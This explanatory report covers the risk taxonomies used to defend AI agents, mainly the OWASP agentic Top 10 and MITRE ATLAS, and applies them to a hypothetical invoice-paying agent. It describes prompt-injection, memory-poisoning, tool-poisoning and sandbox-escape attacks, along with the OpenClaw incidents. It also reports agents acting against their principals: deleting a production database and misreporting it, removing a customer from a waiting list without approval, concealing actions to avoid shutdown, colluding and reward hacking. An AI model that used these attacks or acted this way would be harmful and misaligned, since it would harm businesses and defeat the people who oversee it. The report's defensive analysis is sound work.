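# How risk taxonomies for AI agents shape what developers defend against

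## What a risk taxonomy for AI agents is

A risk taxonomy for AI agents is a published scheme that sorts the ways an agent can cause or suffer harm into named categories. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, memory or other agents. Companies that deploy agents consult these taxonomies when deciding what to defend against. Two of the main ones are the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks from a community of software-security practitioners, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack methods from a US non-profit research organisation. The others are several documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and AI laboratories' own frameworks.

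These lists differ in the kinds of things they include, and they sometimes use the same word in two senses. A vendor's claim that its agent is "covered" by a list therefore means little until the buyer knows what the list includes and what evidence supports each entry.

### From chatbot to agent

An AI agent acts on its own output, whereas a chatbot leaves a person to decide what to do with its answer. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives the model tools and lets it take a range of actions with them. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, traces the development from a company chatbot that looks things up in internal documents, to a single agent that plans, remembers and uses tools, to a group of agents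 in which a central agent distributes the work.

When an agent has tools, wrong text can lead to wrong actions. The best-known cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it, written to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. It works because a language model has no clear boundary between instructions and data, as FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, told NIST. A sentence hidden in an email is enough, and the attacker needs no access to the victim's systems. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compares the result to remote code execution, in which an outsider runs commands on someone else's machine. Prompt injection can work even if the tools have no bugs, because the attacker steers the model that chooses among them. A filter that checks only the agent's final answer may miss the attack,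 because the answer can be harmless even when the tool call does damage.

A falsehood stored in an agent's memory can persist after the task that introduced it. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a false entry planted in an assistant's memory influences how it checks a supplier payment against policy. The assistant tells a finance employee that the payment has passed, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment.

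Agents also hold permissions delegated to them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote, describes a scenario in which a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The audit log looks normal because the trusted agent performed every action in it. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a trusted program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

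The fourth addition is other agents. If one agent fully trusts another, an attacker who compromises the second can also reach the first. Errors can also spread without an attacker, when one agent invents a fact and the next accepts it as true. Nguyen and colleagues write that approval screens often show a person the first agent's intended action but not that a second agent calls the payment system and a third edits the financial database.

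They also complain more broadly that most existing frameworks are designed for software that follows fixed steps, keeps no state between runs, has clear trust boundaries and receives attacks in recognisable form. Many companies agree that agents are different. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed more than 80 comments sent to NIST and found that commenters treated agents as distinct from both ordinary software and chatbots. The most common request, however, was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks, and the Australian Signals Directorate likewise wants AI security handled within established cyber security practice. There is therefore wide agreement that agents fail in new ways, but much less support for a new regime to deal with them.

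### What developers do with a list

A team starts with threat modelling, which means writing down before deployment what could go wrong with the system, who might cause it and what would stop them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends doing this with up-to-date taxonomies and names OWASP and MITRE ATLAS. The taxonomy's entries can then become test cases for the people who try to break the system, questions in a buyer's security questionnaire, and headings under which an auditor asks for evidence. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, reports that without a shared vocabulary teams often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. That seems right, though teams can also treat a list of ten headings as a checkbox exercise.

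The central problem with relying on lists is that a risk may get no budget if it is missing from the list or has no test. Nobody is prompted to ask about a missing risk, and without a test, nobody can tell whether spending money on a listed risk did any good. Both gaps exist, but their effect on budgets is inferred from how companies use lists and has not been measured.

Missing entries are easier to document. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats and found five that none of them addressed. The Australian Signals Directorate also cautions that existing lists may not fully capture attacks unique to agents. It was referring to ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language-model applications, not OWASP's newer list for agents.

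*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) shows how a product can be mapped to a risk taxonomy without checking for every risk in it. The paper presents a guardrail, software that screens an agent's inputs and outputs, and maps its risk categories to the OWASP agentic list. The categories match six of the list's ten entries. The missing four are supply-chain weaknesses, insecure messages between agents, cascading failures and rogue agents, and three of these concern what agents do to one another or on their own account. The gap isn't improper, since a company might well catch these failures elsewhere, but a buyer who hears only that the product "maps to OWASP" would not know to look for other protection.

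### What the lists count

The lists contain four kinds of entry, which I illustrate here with a false invoice. A *risk* is a harmful thing that may happen, such as a company paying a criminal. An *attack technique* is a method that an adversary uses, such as hiding an instruction in the invoice email. An adversary is a person or group who deliberately attacks or manipulates a system from outside or inside, so unintended harm does not fit naturally in a list of techniques. A *control* is a specific safeguard that can be put in place and checked, such as a log or a permission limit that makes the payment system refuse any bank account missing from the vendor database. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a laboratory promises stronger safeguards. It concerns what a model could do in the worst case, for instance in a cyberattack, so it has little relevance to a false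 invoice.

| Publication | Publisher | What it counts | Written for | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Risks, ten of them | Developers and defenders of agents | Voluntary |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Adversaries' aims and techniques | Security teams doing threat modelling | Voluntary |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Governance functions | Organisations that build or use AI | Voluntary |
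| SP 800-53 and its planned AI overlays | NIST | Controls | Teams that secure information systems | Voluntary for private companies |
| Laboratories' own frameworks | Each laboratory | Capability thresholds | The laboratory's decisions about its models | The laboratory's own promise |

All of these are voluntary for a private deployer unless a law or contract adopts them.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework fits none of the four units. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that it describes functions an organisation should carry out and does not list specific risks, so it makes no sense to count how many of OWASP's ten risks it covers. *Mind The Gap* (2026) adds that the framework has no separate definition of agentic AI. A single publication can also mix units. OWASP's agentic work links its threats to controls such as sandboxing and monitoring, according to *A Survey of Agentic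 AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), while some governance frameworks leave technical enforcement to the underlying systems.

For agents, the list of controls is also the least finished. An overlay adapts a control catalogue to one kind of system. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still described its single-agent and multi-agent overlays as proposed use cases. The title reflects a September 2026 executive order under which US agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI". NIST's centre for the subject, formerly CAISI, is now CAISSI for the same reason.

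Companies use a document called a crosswalk to match the entries of one framework to those of another. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), designed for audits, includes a crosswalk from its eight categories to other frameworks. Bias, privacy and security have close matches in ten or more of them. Agentic risks have strong matches only in frameworks written specifically for agents, so a company that uses a general AI framework may never encounter them.

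A voluntary taxonomy may not be entirely voluntary in practice. OWASP cannot force anyone to use its lists, yet Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, report that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft already refer to or embed its earlier catalogue of agent threats. The three help lead the project and were announcing its new list, so they had reason to stress its reach. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect a published NIST standard to become the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence suits, and from there to enter government purchasing rules and insurers' criteria. They cite no court case to support this forecast, but it gives developers a practical reason to care about the exact wording of an entry.

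### Security and safety

Security concerns harm from an adversary attacking the system, while safety concerns harm that the system does without an attacker. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a real case of the second kind, in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not undo it. The agency called it specification gaming, which means achieving a stated goal in a way that defeats its intention.

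Official documents draw the line in different places. NIST's January 2026 request on security covered attacks and planted backdoors, but also uncompromised models that pursue the wrong objectives. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, separates "AI under attack", where the AI is the object, from misuse or malfunction, where it is the subject. When a criminal gets a model's help with a weapon, that is misuse, because nobody has attacked the model.

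NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written with two other US agencies, defines a "control incident" as one where agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. A payment caused by prompt injection therefore counts as instructed and is not treated as the primary cause of a control incident, whereas an unauthorised payment that the agent decided to make by itself can be a control incident. The older US definition of a cybersecurity incident depends partly on someone acting "without lawful authority". According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

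Scheming is one of the two kinds of failure that are hardest to fit into risk taxonomies. An AI system schemes when it covertly pursues aims its developers or users did not intend while appearing to comply. This concealment distinguishes scheming from an honest error or an open shortcut.

Collusion occurs when two or more agents coordinate against the interests of those they work for, whether or not an attacker is involved. It can defeat a safeguard that relies on one agent checking another, even when each agent's actions look acceptable when viewed separately.

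Sotiropoulos's summary of OWASP's tenth entry, Rogue Agents, includes agents that collude, and the Australian Signals Directorate describes agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid shutdown. These descriptions don't show whether anyone tests for such behavior.

### A purchasing agent and its approver

A hypothetical manufacturer pays about 400 supplier invoices a month. An AI purchasing agent handles the invoices and proposes payments, and an approving agent built on the same language model checks the proposals. About 360 of the invoices are for $10,000 or less, and no person looks at those before payment.

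| | Purchasing agent | Approving agent | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Supplier email, the vendor database, its own saved notes on suppliers | The proposal, the vendor database, messages from the purchasing agent | A one-page summary by the purchasing agent and the approving agent's recommendation |
| May do | Save notes; propose a payment with supplier, amount, bank account and reason | Approve up to $10,000 per payment and $50,000 per day; return a proposal with a question | Approve or refuse anything above either limit |
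| May not do | Release money or edit the vendor database | Read supplier email or edit the vendor database | No restriction, but sees nothing within the limits |

Once an agent approves a proposal, the payment system sends the money to the bank account listed in it. The company relies on that agent, not the payment system, to check the account against the vendor database. A log records every tool call and every message between the agents, but staff open it only when someone complains.

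Suppose an AI purchasing agent sends $9,400 owed to a packaging supplier to the wrong account. The type of failure depends on the cause, which the bank statement doesn't show. If hidden text in an email supplied the account number, this is prompt injection, a security failure. If the agent had instructions to clear a backlog by Friday and filled in an account it had not verified, it is a safety failure, because there was no attacker.

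The company's approval process roughly matches what the Australian Signals Directorate currently recommends, which is approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes and by a human as well when the stakes are high. But the Directorate also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and paying suppliers doesn't seem to qualify.

Its recommendation on multi-agent approval does not specify different models, either. Two agents running on the same model may share a blind spot, so a text that misleads the first has a fair chance of misleading the second. The limits also leave gaps. Four payments of $9,000 can settle a $36,000 invoice without a human seeing any of them, and five payments of $10,000 can leave the company in a day with only the agents' approval.

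## Listing what can go wrong with OWASP

A developer looking for the weak points in a purchasing workflow will probably start with OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. The non-profit community has published free lists of software risks since 2003, and its Generative AI Security Project now maintains several that apply to agents. These lists overlap and sometimes put the same failure in different categories.

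### How OWASP makes its lists

Volunteers from security companies, banks, universities and public bodies write the lists. A core team ran a public consultation on a draft of the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and a board of outside experts reviewed the result. OWASP (2025) reports more than 100 contributors and over a year of work, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues report hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments. The review board included Apostol Vassilev, who leads NIST's work on attacks against AI, and two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. Sotiropoulos also lists JPMorgan, Airbus and Britain's financial regulator among the organisations that took part in the consultation.

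This process quickly gathers practical experience that a single company could hardly match. But the resulting list reflects the risks that contributors have seen or fear, and many of them sell defences against those risks. Michael Bargury, a member of the review board, is also chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and the project takes sponsorship from security vendors such as F5 and WitnessAI. These ties don't show that the list is slanted, but it may favour risks that a product can block over risks that require a company to change how it works.

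OWASP ranks its older list, the Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications, largely by practitioners' votes. The agentic list was written by a group within OWASP, the Agentic Security Initiative (ASI). OWASP's announcements of that list mention comments and expert review but no vote, so the numbering is not good evidence that ASI01 is a bigger risk than ASI09.

### From 17 threats to ten entries

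The agentic documents began in February 2025 with a taxonomy called Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations. Its version 1.1, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), appeared that December with 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17. A developer finds the relevant ones by answering six questions about the agent:

- Does it work out its own steps toward a goal?
- Does it rely on stored memory?
- Does it act through tools?
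- Does the system depend on authentication, meaning proof of who is making a request?
- Does it need people in order to work?
- Does it involve several agents?

Each "yes" adds a group of threats, and six "playbooks" give measures to prevent, detect and respond to them. Most of the threats would not apply to an assistant that only searches documents. For the purchasing agent and its approver, the answer to all six questions is "yes", so every group of threats applies to that company.

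OWASP also appears to have revised the taxonomy without updating all of the older text. The threat model chapter still explains why OWASP added no separate threat for the supply chain (the outside components from which developers build an agent), but the same chapter lists one as T17. A citation of a threat number therefore needs to include the version.

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications followed on 9 December 2025. OWASP (2025) presents it as a starting point distilled from its broader guidance, and some threats no longer have their own entry. One is T8, which covers actions that nobody can trace afterwards because the logs are poor. "Agent Untraceability" does appear in a separate list that OWASP uses to score the severity of agent vulnerabilities. The lack of a Top 10 entry matters to a company whose staff check the logs only when someone complains.

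OWASP's later work has moved from naming risks toward building defences. In September 2026, OWASP (2026) announced that it had been given the Agent Control Standard, a specification for enforcing rules while an agent runs. *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, published on 10 November 2026, is a guide for builders that covers architecture, identity, access, runtime protection and testing for both single agents and groups of agents.

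When comparing documents about OWASP's Top 10, it is safer to match entries by number than by name, because the names vary. OWASP's press release uses "Agent Behavior Hijacking" where the launch post uses "Agent Goal Hijack", and Sotiropoulos's slides use both. The slides also use both "Injection" and "Poisoning" for the sixth entry.

### The ten entries

Three of the entries concern what gets into an agent. In **ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack**, an attacker uses prompt injection to change what the agent is trying to do. According to Sotiropoulos, the planted text may arrive in an email, a PDF or another agent's output. OWASP's example is EchoLeak, in which an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data without the user clicking on anything. The main defences are to screen incoming text and to lock the agent's goal so that the text cannot change it.

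**ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning**, is similar, except that the agent stores the planted text and acts on it later. In OWASP's example, an attacker wrote text designed to enter the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, and Gemini gave wrong answers weeks later. The defence is to check information before the agent saves it. OWASP also recommends recording where each memory came from and keeping snapshots so that staff can restore an earlier state.

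In **ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities**, harmful content arrives in a component the agent trusts, such as a tool, a prompt template or an external agent. OWASP cites an exploit of GitHub's connector for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to tools. In Sotiropoulos's description, the tool returns output that suggests further actions, and the agent carries them out with its own credentials. Developers can respond by accepting only signed components, locking their versions and running third-party tools in isolation.

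Other entries concern the powers an agent has. **ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation**, covers harm done with legitimate tools and valid permissions. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list the case of Amazon Q, a coding agent, under this entry. An attacker put a prompt into the agent's code repository telling it to wipe the user's system, and Amazon unknowingly published the update. The prompt did not run as intended. OWASP's taxonomy of the same month lists the case under the supply chain instead. Both choices are defensible, since the supply chain heading describes how the prompt arrived and ASI02 describes what it would have done. Developers restrict which tools an agent can call and require approval for individual actions to limit such misuse.

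**ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse**, occurs when an agent inherits more authority than its task requires. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a programming assistant whose powerful GitHub credential leaks to a weaker agent when they hand off work. An attacker can then ask the weaker agent to make a private repository public. The remedy is to issue credentials that work only for a single workflow and recheck authorisation at each step.

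**ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution**, applies to agents that write or run code. The security firm Positive Security demonstrated it on AutoGPT, an early open-source agent. Instructions on a web page led AutoGPT to download and run a script, which escaped the container meant to isolate it. Developers need a well-configured sandbox and should have a person check any generated code that will run with high privileges.

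The next two entries concern how agents interact. **ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication**, covers messages that an attacker can forge, alter or replay. For example, an attacker might register a fake agent with a copied description, and the real agents would send it their instructions. Signed messages and mutual authentication prevent this. **ASI08, Cascading Failures**, covers errors that spread from one agent to others. In Sotiropoulos's example, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents shut down the network in response. The false alarm may come from an attacker or from an error by the model. Rate limits and barriers between groups of agents contain the damage.

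In **ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation**, a person approves something harmful because the agent sounds sure of it, as in the fraudulent supplier payment described earlier. As defences, the security vendor Aikido recommends requiring confirmation of sensitive actions, showing clear risk indicators, keeping logs that nobody can alter, and avoiding persuasive language in critical workflows. **ASI10, Rogue Agents**, covers agents that depart from their purpose and act on their own.

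Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that the entries on the OWASP list "are not theoretical risks", but their launch post names cases for only six of the ten: ASI01, ASI02, ASI04, ASI05, ASI06 and ASI10. Two of the other four, ASI07 and ASI08, are the entries most directly about agents dealing with one another. They may well be serious, but the evidence for them at launch was thinner.

### What "Rogue Agents" covers

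Descriptions of ASI10 differ on whether it covers an agent that nobody attacked. Sotiropoulos's one-line summary refers to "compromised or malicious agents", which suggests an attacker. The fuller description in the same slides adds agents that become misaligned, meaning they pursue something other than what their developers intended, and lists gradual drift in behaviour among the causes. Its example is the Replit coding agent that deleted a production database and misreported what had happened, without any attacker involved. The launch post likewise refers to "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

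Vendors have carried this ambiguity into their own versions. Snyk's *Rogue agents*, a lesson for developers, defines them as "malicious or compromised", and Auth0, which sells identity software, writes only of compromised agents. Aikido uses "compromised or misaligned", while Microsoft includes agents that drift. The difference could matter in a contract, because a supplier's promise to protect against "malicious or compromised" agents may not cover a customer whose agent went wrong by itself.

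PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a vendor's summary, defines the entry by how an agent behaves after it has diverged from its purpose, whatever caused the divergence. A prompt injection can start the process, but the resulting behaviour is what makes the agent rogue. The patterns listed include scheming, collusion, self-replication and reward hacking, which means raising a measured score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. In one example, an agent that nobody has attacked is told to minimise costs and deletes the production backups because that saves the most money.

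On this evidence, ASI10 does cover agents that haven't been attacked, and it names concealment, collusion and reward hacking, so it would be wrong to say OWASP left these failures out. A better criticism is that ASI10 groups hijacked agents with spontaneously deceptive ones, although the two call for different investigations. OWASP's older taxonomy separated them, but imperfectly. T13 covers malicious or compromised agents, and T7, Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors, covers harmful strategies that develop "without direct malicious input", but the longer description of T7 begins with attackers exploiting prompt injection.

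The prescribed controls are much stronger on containment than on detection. Sotiropoulos advises monitoring agents for drift, unexpected tool use and new communication partners, and treating anomalies like an insider threat, meaning a dishonest employee. The slides also recommend regular red teaming for rogue behaviour. For T7, OWASP suggests checking whether an agent behaves consistently, using other models to verify its truthfulness and probing it with adversarial tests, and adds that the threat is "at an early stage". None of this advice specifies a test scenario, a number of trials or a result that would count as failure, so a team could report that it had followed the advice after a single brief red-teaming exercise.

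Snyk goes into more detail, much of it apparently its own. It proposes a machine-readable statement of what each agent should read, do and produce, which the surrounding software enforces even when the agent's permissions are wider. In its fictional example, an agent that indexes company documents reads a planted memo and starts ranking documents by how often people open them, and security warnings disappear from the search results. Every action was within the agent's permissions. Snyk concedes that such statements of intent are an emerging practice and that most teams have never written one. The example begins with an attack, so it does not show how to recognise an agent whose behaviour changed without one.

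Snyk also suggests that a "watchdog" agent that monitors others should have a narrower scope and simpler reasoning than they do, and no power except to raise an alert. But in the purchasing workflow, the company's approving agent uses the same model as the purchasing agent and can approve $50,000 a day. Aikido lists approval agents that silently approve unsafe actions as an example of ASI10, so this safeguard can itself introduce the risk.

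### Votes and incidents in the 2026 LLM list

In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, the first to rank risks partly by incident records. According to ReversingLabs, a software-security company that quotes the project's founder, Steve Wilson, the team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automated classifiers found enough detail in 6,639 of them (86 percent) to sort them by risk. *The hardest AI security problems…* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking and practitioners' judgement for three quarters. OWASP's announcement confirms the method but mentions only "thousands" of incidents and gives no weights.

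The largest change for users of agents was the rise of Excessive Agency from sixth place to third. This is the risk that a system holds more tools, permissions or freedom to act than it needs. In the announcement, Bargury says he considers it the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record match most clearly. They differed on other risks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection remains the biggest LLM risk despite limited incidents, and Invicti, a vendor of security testing, notes that Misinformation ranked far higher in the record than in the vote.

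Using incidents is better than relying on opinion alone, since experts can all be worried about the same fashionable attack. But the number of reported incidents depends on how often something happens, how often anyone notices, and how often those who notice report it, so a risk that victims seldom detect will look rare.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Suppose each risk receives a vote and an incident score, both between 0 and 1, and the most-reported risk has an incident score of 1. The total is 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incident score. Two risks each cause 1,000 incidents a year, and voters give both 0.6. Victims report 200 incidents of the first but only 8 of the second, because they rarely discover those.

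| | Reports | Vote | Incident score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible risk | 200 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Hidden risk | 8 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.46 |

Voters would have to raise their score for the hidden risk from 0.60 to 0.92 to bring it level with the other. OWASP may combine ranks instead of scores, which would change the figures but not the direction of the bias. Giving the vote a quarter of the weight still leaves experts room to correct for that bias. They may have done so for prompt injection, which kept first place with few recorded incidents, although it could also have done so because experts overrated it.

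The choice of databases probably adds to the problem. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in named products, so they would not normally include a company's badly designed approval process or two agents that cooperate against their employer. In the purchasing example, a supplier who does not receive $9,400 will complain, so the company will learn about the loss. It may still record the loss as a payment error, since the bank statement does not show the cause. If the agents instead overpaid a genuine supplier by 3 percent every month, perhaps nobody would complain.

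OWASP has not said that it will rank the next agentic list this way. If it does, ASI10 would probably be at the greatest disadvantage, because concealment is part of the risk it describes.

### Least agency

OWASP attaches the principle of "least agency" to its agentic list. The principle builds on the older security rule of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task requires. Least agency applies the same restraint to autonomy, meaning what an agent can decide without asking. Auth0 describes autonomy as a new variable that agents have introduced.

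The purchasing agent shows why the two rules differ. Its privileges are fairly narrow, but it chooses the bank account to which the payment system sends the money. It doesn't need to make that choice, because it could submit a supplier number, an invoice and an amount, and the payment system could look up the account. Nor does the approving agent need to compare account numbers with the database. Ordinary software does an exact comparison more reliably than a language model, and persuasive text in an email can't change the result.

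Wilson's recommendations for preventing Excessive Agency, as Constantin reports them, are similar. They include read-only tools in place of general connectors, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a checkpoint that enforces policy between the model and other systems, and human approval for anything hard to reverse.

Least agency is harder to apply where an agent's judgement has some value, because autonomy has no unit of measurement and the minimum an agent needs depends on how much work a company hopes to hand over. OWASP's own playbooks differ on when a person should approve an agent's actions. The one on tools calls for explicit user approval whenever an agent performs a financial function, while the one on human oversight recommends automating low-risk approvals, since reviewers who face too many requests stop reading them carefully. For the manufacturer, the stricter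 rule would mean about 17 more approvals every working day. One employee could probably manage that, but the summaries would have to be good enough for the approvals to be useful.

### The ten entries in the purchasing workflow

A useful entry should leave the developer with something to build or check. The table applies each one to the manufacturer's two agents.

| Entry | How it could occur | Task for the developer |
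|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal Hijack | Hidden text in a supplier's email supplies a new bank account | Make the payment system take the account from the vendor database |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent splits a $36,000 invoice into four payments of $9,000 | Apply the limit to each invoice as well as each payment |
| ASI03 Privilege Abuse | The purchasing agent obtains the approving agent's credential | Issue separate short-lived credentials and test that the payment system rejects the wrong one |
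| ASI04 Supply Chain | An update to the email-reading tool contains hidden instructions | List all components, fix their versions and review updates |
| ASI05 Code Execution | Neither agent needs to run code | Confirm that no code-running tool is switched on |
| ASI06 Memory Poisoning | A saved note falsely states that a supplier has changed banks | Ban bank details from notes and record the source of each note |
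| ASI07 Agent Communication | Someone forges an approval message | Sign messages and verify the signature before payment |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | The approving agent accepts an account that the purchasing agent invented | Refuse any approval without a logged database check |
| ASI09 Human Trust | The reviewer relies on a summary that the purchasing agent wrote | Show the original invoice and the database record beside the summary |
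| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent conceals what it is doing, or both cooperate against the company | Build a switch that stops both agents and revokes their credentials |

Eight of the entries lead to a specific change that a tester can verify. ASI05 requires only a quick check of the configuration, at least until someone gives the agents a new tool. ASI10 leads to a more limited task, because the developer can test whether the kill switch works, but the entry gives no comparable way to tell when to use it.

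Defenses also differ in how much protection they provide per day of work. Taking the account number from the vendor database prevents a misdirected payment whether the agent got the wrong number from an email or a poisoned note, or made it up, so it addresses much of ASI01, ASI06 and ASI08. A developer who worked through the list in order might instead start with an elaborate filter for supplier emails, which covers only one of those sources and will sometimes fail.

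That change would not stop the agents from paying a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived. The account would match the database, the amount could be under $10,000, and both agents would have used their tools as intended. To catch such a payment, someone has to compare it with the delivery records, which neither agent can read.

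## Tracing an attack with MITRE ATLAS

A developer can check for each of OWASP's ten risks separately, but an attack on the purchasing agent would involve several of them in a particular order. MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) helps a defender write down the steps in order and decide where to interrupt the attack.

### Tactics, techniques and case studies

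MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Both are grids in which each column is a tactic, the attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting into a system or stealing passwords. Under each tactic, MITRE lists techniques, which are methods of achieving that aim, and divides some of them into sub-techniques. For example, LLM Prompt Injection is technique AML.T0051, and its indirect form, in which the attacker's text is in something the model reads, is sub-technique AML.T0051.001. MITRE also matches techniques to defences, called mitigations, and each of its case studies describes one attack as a sequence of techniques.

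Fourteen of ATLAS's 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, according to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts. The other two are AI Model Access, which concerns how much of the model an attacker can reach, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on it. The guide describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, found inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. An AI agent that approves requests is a similar target, though a persuasive message may be enough to fool it.

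Since September 2025, MITRE has also given each technique a maturity level, which records how strong the evidence for it is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" means a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

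The levels don't measure how common a technique is, since a single real incident is enough for "realized". A technique can also have a higher level than some of its sub-techniques. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, rates AI Agent Tool Poisoning as realized, but only one of its three sub-techniques has that level. That sub-technique covers malicious code inside a tool, such as an email tool that secretly copies messages to an attacker. MITRE rates hidden instructions in a tool's description as demonstrated, and poisoned answers from a tool as only feasible.

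### Versions and growth

The catalogue has grown quickly, largely because of agents.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0, November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| 2026.05, May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 70 | 35 | 57 |

The November figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's changelog, and most of the May figures come from CyberDefenders. The number of mitigations in the last row is from EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), published in August. EC-Council gives 170 techniques and CyberDefenders about 101, but the counts are consistent because EC-Council's includes sub-techniques.

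The sixteenth tactic was Lateral Movement, in which an attacker moves from one system to another. MITRE notes there that agents are valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. The July release (2026.07) keeps the 16 tactics and adds the three sub-techniques on poisoned tools. ATLAS is still much smaller than its parent framework, ATT&CK. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks.

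*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now publishes an ATLAS release every month. A vendor's claim to cover "all ATLAS techniques" therefore needs a release number and a date.

### What a security vendor contributed

Zenity, the agent-security company whose chief technology officer sat on OWASP's review board, supplied most of ATLAS's first techniques for agents. Zenity says that it and MITRE adapted 14 techniques and sub-techniques from its open-source catalogue, the AI Agents Attack Matrix. All 14 are among the 15 new entries in MITRE's notes for version 5.0.0.

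Most of these entries describe what an intruder can do with an agent that a company already runs. The intruder might find out which tools the agent has and which events trigger it, steal passwords from its configuration file, or edit that file so that every agent sharing it behaves differently. AI Agent Context Poisoning covers false or malicious text in an agent's memory or in a long conversation.

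Zenity contributed to five more techniques in the first update of 2026. One of them, AI Agent Clickbait, covers web pages designed to make a browsing agent click or copy something harmful. In Zenity's hypothetical example, an agent researching suppliers for a procurement team finds hidden instructions in a web page, downloads a file and runs an internal tool on it. The manufacturer's purchasing agent can't browse the web, so the technique would apply only if someone gave it a browser.

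The company has a commercial interest in the catalogue. It tells readers that alignment with frameworks such as ATLAS is becoming a "procurement signal", and if buyers start asking vendors for that alignment, a vendor that helped write the entries has an advantage. That doesn't make the entries wrong. Anyone can inspect the original matrix, and MITRE gave one of the five later techniques, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, its lowest maturity level, which suggests that it didn't simply accept the vendor's claims.

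As with OWASP's list, any bias is more likely to lie in which attacks get written up. A company that monitors agents tends to notice attacks that leave traces in tool calls, memory and configuration files. Zenity also took part in both projects, so a buyer shouldn't count agreement between ATLAS and OWASP about a threat as two independent findings.

Cunningham and Dotter credit a MITRE project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They thank 16 participating companies, including Microsoft, Siemens and five banks.

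### The OpenClaw investigation

In February 2026 MITRE applied the catalogue to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts on its users' own systems without continuous supervision. MITRE (2026) examined four incidents from a period of ten days:

- A security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read passwords for connected services and, by typing into the chat window, gain full control of the container in which the agent ran.
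- Researchers published a "skill", an add-on for the agent, with a malicious prompt hidden inside. They exploited software flaws to make it look trustworthy, and it passed 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- Another researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings, turn off its requests for confirmation and run commands on the user's machine.
- The security company HiddenLayer hid a prompt injection in a web page. OpenClaw ran a script that planted instructions in its own future prompts, and an attacker could then send it new commands from a remote server.

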